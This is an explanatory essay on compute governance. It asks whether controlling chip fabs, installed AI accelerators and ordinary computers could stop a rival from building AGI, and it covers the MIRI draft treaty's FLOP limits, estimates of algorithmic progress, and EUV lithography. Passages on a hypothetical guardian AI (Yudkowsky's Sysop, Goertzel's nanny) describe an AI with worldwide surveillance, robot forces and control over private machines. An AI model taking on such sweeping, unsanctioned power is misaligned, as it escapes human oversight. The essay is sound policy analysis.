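# Could control of chip factories, existing chips and ordinary computers stop a rival from building AGI?

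## What would a blocker have to control, and why start with hardware?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do almost any intellectual work that people do. Artificial superintelligence would do all of it better than they can. Leading AI companies often name one or the other as their goal. Some researchers think such a system could escape human control and kill everyone, while others fear what a hostile government would do with it. People in both groups have looked for ways to prevent anyone from building it. A blocker is whoever attempts this, whether a single state, a coalition of states, or perhaps one day an AI that guards against other AIs. A rival is any state, company or group that tries to build AGI despite the blocker's prohibition. The blocker has to withhold something the rival needs to build AGI, and most proposals focus on computing hardware.

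### Why chips and not code

AI developers need data, algorithms, computing power ("compute") and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compared the four as objects of regulation and rated compute the easiest to govern on every count it considered. Once an algorithm is published, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Data leak in much the same way. Skilled people are harder to copy, but a free country can do little to restrict their thinking, and there is no good unit for measuring talent.

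A chip is a physical object in one place, and whoever holds it can cut off everyone else's access by disconnecting it. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed on a data sheet. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide because they use so much power. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draws more than 25 megawatts before networking and cooling. They acknowledge that a state could put a data centre underground or inside a factory, and that inspectors could find the building without learning what its computers are doing.

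Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), an early book-length attempt to work out how to build a safe superintelligence, argued that no agreement could stop AI, because growing computing power would bring it within reach of defiant nations, then factions, and finally "a lone hacker in a basement". He would not believe in a worldwide retreat from computing until he saw one from nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses. His argument is somewhat weaker now that frontier AI depends on specialised chips. A single company in Taiwan makes almost all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A blocker could cut off those chips without restricting ordinary computers, but that works only while AGI needs such chips. Yudkowsky's objection would apply again if rivals learned to train AGI on ordinary machines.

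Yudkowsky's own institute, called the Singularity Institute in 2001 and now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), favours the kind of halt he thought impossible. In November 2025 four of its staff published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty of fifteen articles with commentary that borrows heavily from nuclear arms control. The United States and China would lead it, each with a veto, and a technical body would coordinate tracking and inspection. Member states would cap the size of training runs, gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into declared facilities, monitor the factories that make the chips and restrict research into better algorithms. If sanctions failed, they could attack the facilities of anyone still building superintelligence. The treaty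 is aimed at superintelligence rather than AGI as such, but because nobody can tell in advance what a new model will be able to do, it limits the amount of computation, which would also restrict a large AGI project. Scher and colleagues believed the plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it at once, but admitted that the political will did not exist.

### Training, running and the arithmetic of compute

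Training is the stage in which a developer's computers adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Running the finished model is called inference. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working together, but a single copy of the trained model runs on relatively little hardware, as Sastry and colleagues point out. The weights are also a file that a thief can steal or the owner can post online. A blocker who acts only after training has therefore lost most of the advantage of targeting hardware.

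Some of the advantage remains, though, because a rival who wants to run many copies still needs many chips. Chips are also getting better at this job faster than their raw arithmetic would suggest. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026), the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The gap arises because running a model also depends on memory and on the links between chips.

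The unit for measuring a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The count comes from a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give this as one of two ways to estimate the compute used to train a model; the other is to count the operations from the model's design. A chip's peak speed is the number of operations per second listed on its data sheet. Real runs fall well short of it because chips spend part of their time waiting for memory and for one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts large runs at 30 to 50 per cent of peak speed as a rule. The same guide works through the example of iGPT-L, a version of OpenAI's 2020 image model ImageGPT, which took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single Nvidia V100. At 30 per cent of the V100's peak of 125 trillion operations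 per second, that comes to about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Now put the same number of operations on newer chips. The H100's peak is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At the same 30 per cent share, the job takes about 158 chip-days, so sixteen H100s would finish it in ten days. (With the finer 16-bit numbers assumed for ImageGPT, the H100 runs at half that speed and the job takes twenty.)

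Because the terms multiply, a rival can make up for less of one with more of another. If it loses nine tenths of its chips but keeps the rest equally busy, training takes ten times as long. That delay may be very useful to a blocker, but the rival can still finish training. The formula also doesn't show how many FLOP AGI would need, a number that falls as algorithms improve.

Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. A Google TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast by this measure, so it counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. MIRI's drafters use 16-bit speed instead, but the choice seldom matters because most chips slow down in proportion to the length of the numbers they process. Both methods rely on specified peak speeds, so a chip with poor memory or networking will perform worse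 than its rating.

### Layers of hardware and degrees of control

A blocker can't control all computers in the same way. Accelerators are chips built for the matrix arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. New ones come from fabs, factories that make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, so a blocker could cut off the supply by controlling the fabs. But the accelerators already installed in data centres around the world would keep running even if every fab closed. Scher and colleagues argue that even if existing chips become a small fraction of the total, there may still be enough of them to train something dangerous.

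The mass of general-purpose and consumer computers lies below both. They are much slower at this work, but MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts an H100 at only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. There is also no sharp line between AI chips and other advanced chips. The drafters gave up looking for one and measure the total speed of a cluster instead.

Control also comes in degrees, and what matters about each is how a rival could get round it.

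| Degree | What the blocker does | What the rival needs to get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Keeps chips, chipmaking tools or rented computing time from reaching the rival | Another seller, a smuggler or a fab of its own |
| Register | Records where chips are and who holds them | Chips that never entered the record |
| Monitor | Checks what the chips are computing | A disguise for the work, or the nerve to expel the inspectors |
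| Disable | Cuts the power, or locks or removes a part | A repair, or a way past the lock |
| Destroy | Breaks the chips for good | New chips |

Registering and monitoring chips leaves them working and in the owner's hands, which makes breakout possible. Breakout is a dash to build AGI before others can intervene, and a government could begin training the same week it expels the inspectors. Disabling the chips adds a delay equal to the time needed to repair them. Destroying them forces the rival to get new ones, so it achieves little unless the blocker also controls the fabs. MIRI's drafters suggest that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world scrapped both its AI chips and the industry behind them. They still chose to keep the chips under monitoring because they wanted people to be able to keep using existing AI. They are betting that inspection and the will to enforce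 can make up for the shorter warning.

### When a chokepoint is narrow

A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain that a rival needs and few suppliers can provide. Whether it will keep blocking a rival depends on how many suppliers there are, how long the rival would take to replace them, how easily outsiders can see the activity, and how good the substitutes are.

Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest chip patterns. Sastry and colleagues note that these machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival starting from nothing would need a long time to build its own. Controlling them might not be enough, however, because some analysts think a rival could make high-end chips without EUV, though much less efficiently.

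A blocker who controlled Nvidia's chip designs would hold a large share of the market but a rather weak chokepoint. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote, but Google and Amazon already have their own accelerators. Designs can also easily be copied. According to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from a US think tank, designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer at firms with tens of thousands of employees, but the result is a set of files for the fab. Ordinary computers would be an even weaker chokepoint, because they have many makers, people use them everywhere, and one machine can replace another.

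These tests are all matters of degree. If a rival would need ten years to replace a tool, withholding that tool stops the rival for about ten years. Whether that is enough depends on what the blocker means to do with the time.

### Three kinds of blocker

The weakest blocker is a single state with export controls, such as those the United States applies to AI chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Such a state can forbid companies within its legal reach to sell this hardware, but it can't send officials into a foreign data centre to count the chips or switch them off. China is short of chips but still has many. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of the total. One analyst added up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and access to Western cloud services and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another worked backwards from the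 demand for computing and got 2.8 million, but acknowledged that this involved a good deal of guessing. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

A single state may also waver. When the US government was considering whether to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, IFP, a US think tank, pointed out that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips from the H200's generation, which was no longer the newest. A rival denied only the newest chips would still have had access to the generation that most of the leading clusters used.

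A coalition led by the United States and China could do far more, because its members can send inspectors and police into buildings on their own soil. All five degrees of control become possible there, for both new and installed chips. Toward outsiders, the coalition would still depend on export controls and sanctions, with force as a last resort. Scher and colleagues expect the American and Chinese governments each to assume the other is hiding chips, so their draft has each side verify the other with its own intelligence services as well as through the common body. The draft leaves most household computers alone, because a set of chips equivalent to sixteen H100s or less may stay outside the declared facilities. A member may leave on twelve months' notice. If it cooperates, the others could use that year to make sure it keeps no capacity to build superintelligence.

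The idea of a guardian AI, still hypothetical, is older than the chip controls. In Yudkowsky's "Sysop Scenario" (a sysop is a system operator), a friendly superintelligence becomes "one underlying operating system for the Solar System". Yudkowsky compared giving every new superintelligence its own domain to turning over cards in a deck. Most would be good, but sooner or later one would be the ace of spades, an aggressor that swallows everyone who lacks a defence. The Sysop would prevent that. It would also reach into private machines, since Yudkowsky expected it to stop people from creating an AI they could torment on a home computer. Most of the time nobody would notice it. People could do as they liked with their own property, but anyone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get something like an error message. Yudkowsky imagined the Sysop acting through microscopic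 machines sweeping the Earth, but warned that all such speculation might be fundamentally wrong.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed something weaker that engineers might plausibly build. His nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have worldwide surveillance, a large force of robots, and connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and offices. Its goals would include preventing any technology that threatened its work, and handing over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) presented the nanny as a way to prevent the Singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, or to delay it until people understood how to bring it about safely.

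To explain how such a nanny would spot someone building a machine smarter than itself, Goertzel compared it to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. The comparison holds as long as the nanny's rivals are much less intelligent than it is. But he also forbade the nanny to raise its own intelligence quickly, so a project that stayed hidden long enough could overtake it. The plan therefore depends on finding such a project early.

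Goertzel and Yudkowsky both gave their guardians much more to do than block rivals. Goertzel's was to help abolish disease and scarcity, and Yudkowsky's was to offer everyone a new life as software and a share of the Solar System. A guardian that only blocked rivals would need less authority but almost as much reach, because it would still have to know what every capable computer was doing. It could not destroy all accelerators, because it would need some to run on. It would also start without an army of robots. Goertzel accepted that somebody would have to install it, either one party acting without permission or the most powerful governments acting together, and on its first day it would have only the control over fabs and data centres that its makers already had.

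## How much hardware would a rival need?

To decide which buildings to search, a blocker needs a rough idea of how many chips an AGI project requires. It can watch the large data centres and ignore almost everything else if the project needs tens of thousands of accelerators running for months, but if sixteen are enough, it has to look for a couple of servers in a back room. Nobody knows the true number, and it falls as researchers find better ways to train AI. Anyone who designs controls therefore has to guess at a limit and estimate how long that guess will hold.

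### The limits in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues chose two limits for their treaty. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would first have to show the treaty's technical body all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing, and either country could refuse. The developer could use only techniques from an approved list, and the technical body could monitor the run and order a pause if the model began to look worrying. Below 10²² FLOP, people could train what they liked without asking. (The drafters' commentary describes the middle band as needing a report but no approval, which contradicts their own article.)

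The upper limit is slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025. One such model, China's DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The drafters didn't expect models below the limit to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted a margin in case the algorithms improved. They set the lower limit at a level where models had so far seemed harmless and a hobbyist would be unlikely to cross it by accident. They describe all these numbers as guesses.

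The margin is fairly thin, because DeepSeek-V3 used three times the permitted compute and the drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. On that assumption, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 with a legal run after about a year. The drafters don't regard DeepSeek-V3 as dangerous, but the limit would have to keep falling to restrict developers to the same level of capability. The draft lets the technical body lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it.

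### From FLOP to chips and days

The table gives the time each cluster needs to reach a limit. It assumes H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed, or about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip.

| Cluster | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 16 H100s | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days |

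These times are optimistic, because half of peak is the top of the usual range, and they double with 16-bit numbers.

The middle row matters most for the draft, because clusters of that size can stay unregistered. The drafters reason that an illegally large run on such a cluster would be too slow to be feasible. Two years is slow for an AI company, but a patient government might accept it, especially if it expected to end up with the only AGI in the world.

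A cluster of 10,000 H100s, shown in the bottom row, could cross the upper limit over a weekend, so an inspector who visited once a month would arrive too late. At sites of that size, the blocker needs continuous monitoring or a way to stop the chips quickly.

### Better algorithms lower the number

The compute needed for a given capability falls over time, which the calculation so far has left out. In the best-known estimate, a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023, Anson Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell about threefold a year. After five years at that rate, a capability that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵, or about 4 × 10²¹. One H100 could perform that many operations in about 48 days, and sixteen could do it in three. The run would also be below the draft's lower limit, so nobody would have to report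 it.

This arithmetic is the main reason the drafters want to restrict research as well as hardware. They think that without limits on research, any tolerable inspection system would last only a few years. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. Ho and colleagues credited the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with a 7.2-fold saving in computing, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

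Later estimates are mostly higher than threefold, and they vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also led by Ho, combined many tests into one scale of capability. Its main method gave a sixfold fall each year. A cruder comparison of models with similar scores gave about tenfold, but individual comparisons ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Ho reviewed the literature and gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure was between 2-fold and 50-fold. Ho added that this guess might change from day to day.

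The data are bad because companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, and old tests become too easy to distinguish between new models. The statistical models also tend to assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that this assumption alone could have made one of Ho's estimates as much as nine times too fast.

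The highest of the serious estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Aaron Scher, who is also first author on the MIRI draft. Scher estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls after a developer first reaches it. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests, Scher picked out the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average. Taking other evidence into account, Scher guessed 20-fold a year, with a range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

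One reader objected that the method was unreliable because its estimates ranged from 1.15-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year, depending on the score and the choice of data. Scher removed two models that the reader suspected of distorting the result and still got 16-fold and 44-fold. Scher and the reader then forecast how much compute it would take a year later to match a particular DeepSeek model. Their forecasts were much closer than their views of the method, with Scher's implying a 20-fold saving and the reader's about 13-fold. Both thought that threefold was too low.

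This catch-up rate is more relevant to a blocker than the rate at which the leading companies improve, because a rival doesn't have to invent anything if it can repeat on a small cluster what someone else first did on a large one. But the rate comes from years when the leaders kept releasing better models for others to learn from, and a successful halt would end that. Some of the saving also just moves computation from training to use, because newer models need less training but "reason" at length before they answer.

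### Would the gains reach a rival with few chips?

All these estimates describe progress made while training runs kept getting larger. A rival hiding from a blocker would have to stay small, and there is decent evidence that many improvements help small projects less than large ones.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the sources of the gains in algorithmic efficiency from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that these gains reduced the compute needed 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular innovations to measure how much compute each one saved. Together, the innovations they tested gave a saving of less than tenfold at small scale. They estimated from the literature that other innovations added less than another tenfold, so they could account for a saving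 of under 100-fold in all.

They attributed much of the missing progress to innovations that save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. The Transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM, an older kind of language model, to reach an easy target, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the larger runs of 2023 gave a saving of several hundredfold.

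Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how this could mislead people who measure progress. Suppose researchers invent one such method and nothing else. Developers use it in larger runs each year, so its advantage over the old method grows. An analyst who compares the latest models with the old method will then report steady algorithmic progress. If the runs stopped growing, the apparent progress would stop too. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may slow algorithmic progress substantially. They add that researchers confined to small runs might not recognise a good idea, because its advantage might appear only at scale.

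This is good news for a blocker, but the experiments were tiny. The largest used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in about a minute. Ho complains that reaching the size of recent models means "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. A rival with a small hidden cluster would work within that gap, on runs thousands of times larger than the experiments. It would start with the Transformer and everything else already published, but it might lack the next invention of that kind.

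Better data may help small projects more than large ones. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that developers have gained most by replacing random web pages with text chosen or written to teach the skills that tests measure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training models on different combinations of training recipes and public datasets from individual years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and the better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. They suspect that careful selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for useless text.

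Even so, Patel and Han measured a combined improvement of only 1.57-fold a year. Gundlach got about 1.6-fold in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, with the data and model size held fixed. Patel and Han say their number should be lower than Ho's because they left out synthetic data, used easy tests, and trained models too small to benefit from some of the innovations. They also looked only at pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, and much of the recent progress has come from later stages. So 1.57 is probably a low estimate for a rival with modest hardware.

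The table applies five of these rates to a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. The third column gives the time until 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100s can perform in a week, would be enough for the same capability.

| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in FLOP needed | Time to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² | FLOP needed after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small runs | 1.57-fold | 10 years | 1 × 10²³ |
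| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 4.2 years | 4 × 10²¹ |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 2.6 years | 1 × 10²⁰ |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 years | 1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Scher, guess for catch-up | 20-fold | 1.5 years | 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The lower rows of the last column are hard to believe. At 20-fold progress a year, sixteen H100s would need only twenty seconds in 2031 to train what takes them two years now. The high rates surely can't last that long, but two years of tenfold annual progress would be enough to bring the capability down to the draft's lower limit.

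Automated research might speed up algorithmic progress again. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that this progress comes from ordinary research and engineering, which AI may take over fairly early, and that a blocker would then have to monitor ever smaller amounts of hardware. If a halt left capable models running in data centres, they could still do this research unless someone checked what they were working on.

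### How much computation does AGI itself need?

The effect of a falling compute requirement depends on how high it starts. Several years of progress may still leave AGI out of a small rival's reach if it takes a thousand times more compute than the draft allows. But if the right algorithm would run on a few chips, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP may already be too high.

The main reason to think AGI will require very large training runs is the record of deep learning, the method behind all the leading models. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the compute used in notable frontier runs has grown by about 4.5 times a year since 2010, and larger and better runs have produced abilities that smaller models lacked. If AGI comes from continuing this trend, the first project to build it will need an enormous cluster, which anyone trying to stop the project should be able to find.

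Training compute doesn't always rise from one model to the next. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because it concentrated on the later stages of training and applied them to a smaller model. Even if the first AGI needs a giant training run, later ones may not. If the first takes 10²⁷ FLOP and the requirement falls threefold each year, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over six years. At a tenfold fall each year, it would get there in three. The fall would probably be slower if a blocker prevented the first AGI, because others would have no model to copy, but nobody knows how much slower.

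Steven Byrnes, a researcher on AI safety and the brain, thinks the record of deep learning is a poor guide to how much hardware AGI would need. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he takes up an old scenario in which a small team with very little compute, a "brain in a box in a basement", goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within months. On this view, today's models need so much hardware because they lack some principle that the human brain uses, and AGI will take much less once somebody finds that principle.

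Byrnes's estimate of how much less starts from the brain, which shows that human-level intelligence is possible with whatever computation a brain performs. In a report on that question, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses each second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Byrnes prefers the low end of both ranges, arguing that the brain has nearer 10¹⁴ synapses than 10¹⁵ and that a signal may do no more than some simple logic, however complicated the chemistry that carries it. Similarly, an engineer designing a calculator can treat a transistor as a switch, although a full physical model of one needs dozens of parameters. Byrnes's assumptions give about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, roughly a tenth of what an H100 delivers at half its peak 8-bit speed. In 2023 Byrnes gave a 75 per cent chance that one good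 gaming PC could run a human-level AGI at human speed, given a few years to make the algorithm efficient.

That is the compute needed to run an AGI, while the draft's limits apply to training. Byrnes notes that a person takes about twenty years to become a competent engineer. Twenty years at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second comes to about 6 × 10²² FLOP. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a child, it would need only a sixteenth of the compute that the MIRI draft permits, and sixteen H100s could supply that in about 46 days. Over twenty years, Carlsmith's full range comes to between 6 × 10²¹ and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, from just under the draft's lower limit to well over its upper one. At the top of the range, sixteen H100s would need more than a century, and 10,000 would need about 74 days.

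So the dispute over how much a single synapse does could decide whether the treaty's limits would catch an efficient AGI project, and neuroscience can't yet settle it. The memory requirement is also uncertain. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information. After a reader brought up Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, Byrnes raised that limit to 100 gigabytes. That much would be hard to fit in a gaming PC's memory, but two H100s could hold it.

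A more serious doubt is whether anyone can find the algorithm without a lot of computation. Evolution tested designs on countless animals over hundreds of millions of years, and a child's brain starts with the results. If those results include a great deal of fine detail, twenty years of childhood is only the last stage of training, and a rival might need vast amounts of computation to rediscover that detail. Byrnes doubts that there is so much of it and thinks a small team could work out what matters by trial and error. But nobody has done it, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefits of some good ideas appear only at scale, which makes success somewhat less likely for a small team with little hardware.

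People also object that if a much better approach existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that such oversights are rare when a lot of money is at stake, but points to a few, such as the delay in putting wheels on suitcases. Hardly anyone was looking for a better suitcase, whereas thousands of well-paid people are looking for better AI. But most of them work on improving the current approach, and researchers found the Transformer only in 2017.

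The record of deep learning is good evidence about how much compute the next large model will need, but much weaker evidence about the least compute that AGI could need. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would not be robust if another approach succeeded with far less compute. If AGI needs giant training runs, a blocker could rely mainly on controlling large clusters for some years. If Byrnes is right, that control only helps until somebody has the right idea, so the blocker has to restrict research too.

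### Models that already exist

A rival that gets hold of a finished AGI doesn't need to train one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models, which anyone can download, come to about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen could hold such a model. A cluster that small could remain unregistered under the MIRI draft.

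Deleting a dangerous model would not be a reliable fix, because developers make many copies during training, spread over many chips, and save earlier versions as they go. Barnett concludes that even a government that honestly destroyed every copy could not prove it to the others. Both Barnett and the drafters therefore want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once a dangerous model existed, the blocker would have to check what people ran as well as what they trained, and on much smaller clusters. Barnett would set the limit below models that could do much of the work of AI research, since these could help a rival build something worse.

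A rival could also modify an existing model. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these models, so their draft instead forbids using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. But sixteen H100s would reach that limit in 73 days, so keeping unregistered clusters small is a much weaker safeguard against further training than against a full training run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

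A rival could also use a large model to teach a small one, a method called distillation. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the larger language model BERT, using 3 per cent of the training compute. The rival saves this compute only if someone else has already trained the large model. Distillation helps a rival to match an existing model, but doesn't by itself produce a better one. If the best existing model falls short of AGI, the rival still has to develop the missing abilities, though it starts much closer to AGI.

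Running costs are falling as well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming had fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. Much of that came from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, but better algorithms alone cut the price about threefold a year. In a few years, a model that runs on one H100 may therefore match one that fills thirteen today.

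A small cluster can't run many copies at once, or let one copy think for very long on a hard problem. Barnett notes that if a model became dangerous only with a great deal of thinking, the rival might still need a large cluster that inspectors were already watching. A stolen AGI on sixteen chips might be equivalent to a few tireless experts. Whether that is enough to threaten anyone depends on how good they are and whether they can get more chips.

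## Which steps in making AI chips depend on a few suppliers?

Even a rival that needs only a few AI chips must get them made, and only one or two companies can do some of the steps. Nvidia's H100 is a useful example of how these chips are made. Its processor is the size of a postage stamp and has 80 billion transistors. Five stacks of memory sit beside it, and the parts cross several borders before reaching a data centre.

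### Design

Nvidia's engineers lay out the chip with software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, which sell most of the programs for designing advanced chips. All three are subject to US law. In May 2025 the US government made them stop selling to China, then let them resume about six weeks later.

Nvidia's chip designs are a weak chokepoint, since Huawei and others have their own and a rival might steal Nvidia's files. Stolen files would only partly help, because the H100 design is made for one manufacturing process and a rival using a different process would have to redo much of the layout.

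### Printing the pattern

A fab builds a chip on a wafer in layers. The *Strategic report* in the 2025 annual report of ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking tools, lists the steps for each layer. The fab deposits a film of material, coats it with a light-sensitive resist, projects a pattern onto the resist, and bakes and develops it. It then etches away the material that the resist doesn't cover, may fire ions into the silicon, and strips off the remaining resist. Completing all the layers on a wafer can take up to six months.

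Projecting the pattern is called lithography. The smallest feature a machine can print follows from a short formula:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁ stands for other improvements in the optics and the process. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and reach an aperture of 1.35 by keeping a film of water between the lens and the wafer. A standard EUV machine uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, so with the same k₁ it prints features about 3.5 times finer. The Tom's Hardware article *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* puts the limit for a standard EUV machine at 13 nanometres. ASML's newest "High-NA" machines have an aperture of 0.55, which lowers the limit to about 8 nanometres.

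Light of such a short wavelength is hard to make. Inside the machine, a nozzle fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second across a vacuum chamber. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger one turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that the tin atoms lose many of their electrons. The plasma gives off EUV light, which a curved mirror collects.

The light is also hard to steer. Glass absorbs it, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. Air absorbs it too, so the whole path has to be in a near vacuum. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum, each a few nanometres thick, but still reflects only about 70 per cent of the light, so about 3 per cent is left after ten reflections. The mask, which carries the master copy of the pattern, is also a mirror. The mask and wafer move past the beam together, and the machine has to keep them aligned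 to within a nanometre or two.

ASML won its monopoly by spending on EUV for about two decades, while Nikon and Canon, which once led the lithography business, gave up on it. Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML in 2012 to help fund the work. A newcomer would need similar money and patience, as well as suppliers. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, which provide about 80 per cent of the materials in its products. Zeiss in Germany makes the mirrors, and another German firm, Trumpf, makes the laser. The light source comes from a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, which helps give the United States influence over a Dutch product.

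A rival may have some leverage over the suppliers. In 2025 China restricted exports of certain rare earths, which ASML needs for magnets in its machines. China then suspended the restrictions for a year under a trade deal, and ASML reported no material effect on its customers. But anyone relying on ASML to block a rival should probably stockpile magnets beforehand.

### How many machines are there?

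ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments to meet memory demand*. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at about 65 in 2026. It planned to raise that by 30 per cent in 2027, to about 85, and was looking into a further 30 per cent for 2028, which would bring it to about 110. The same increases would raise its capacity for DUV immersion machines from about 130 a year to 220 by 2028.

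*ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that ASML could do all this without new cleanrooms. But the company said in October that its planned capacity would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026).

Counts of installed machines are less reliable. Rallies' *ASML's Installed Base Management Surges on 2025 System Upgrades and EUV Demand* gives more than 200 EUV and more than 1,000 DUV machines, which are best read as loose minimums. ASML's yearly sales from 2018 through 2025 add up to about 300 EUV machines. If ASML carries out its plans, that total will reach around 560 by the end of 2028, so anyone who waits until then to block a rival will have nearly twice as many machines to watch.

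A single EUV machine could print the EUV layers for nearly two million H100s a year. ASML rates its current standard model at 220 wafers an hour. At half that speed, to allow for downtime and slower exposures, it would print nearly a million wafer layers a year. A chip like the H100 needs about fifteen EUV layers, so that is enough for some 64,000 wafers. Each wafer has room for about 60 such chips, and the estimate assumes half of them work. A year's output would have about 70 per cent of the computing power that ChinaTalk's analysts thought all of China had. The machine would be useless without a fab, but anyone trying to block a rival would clearly need to keep track of every such machine.

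### The rest of the fab

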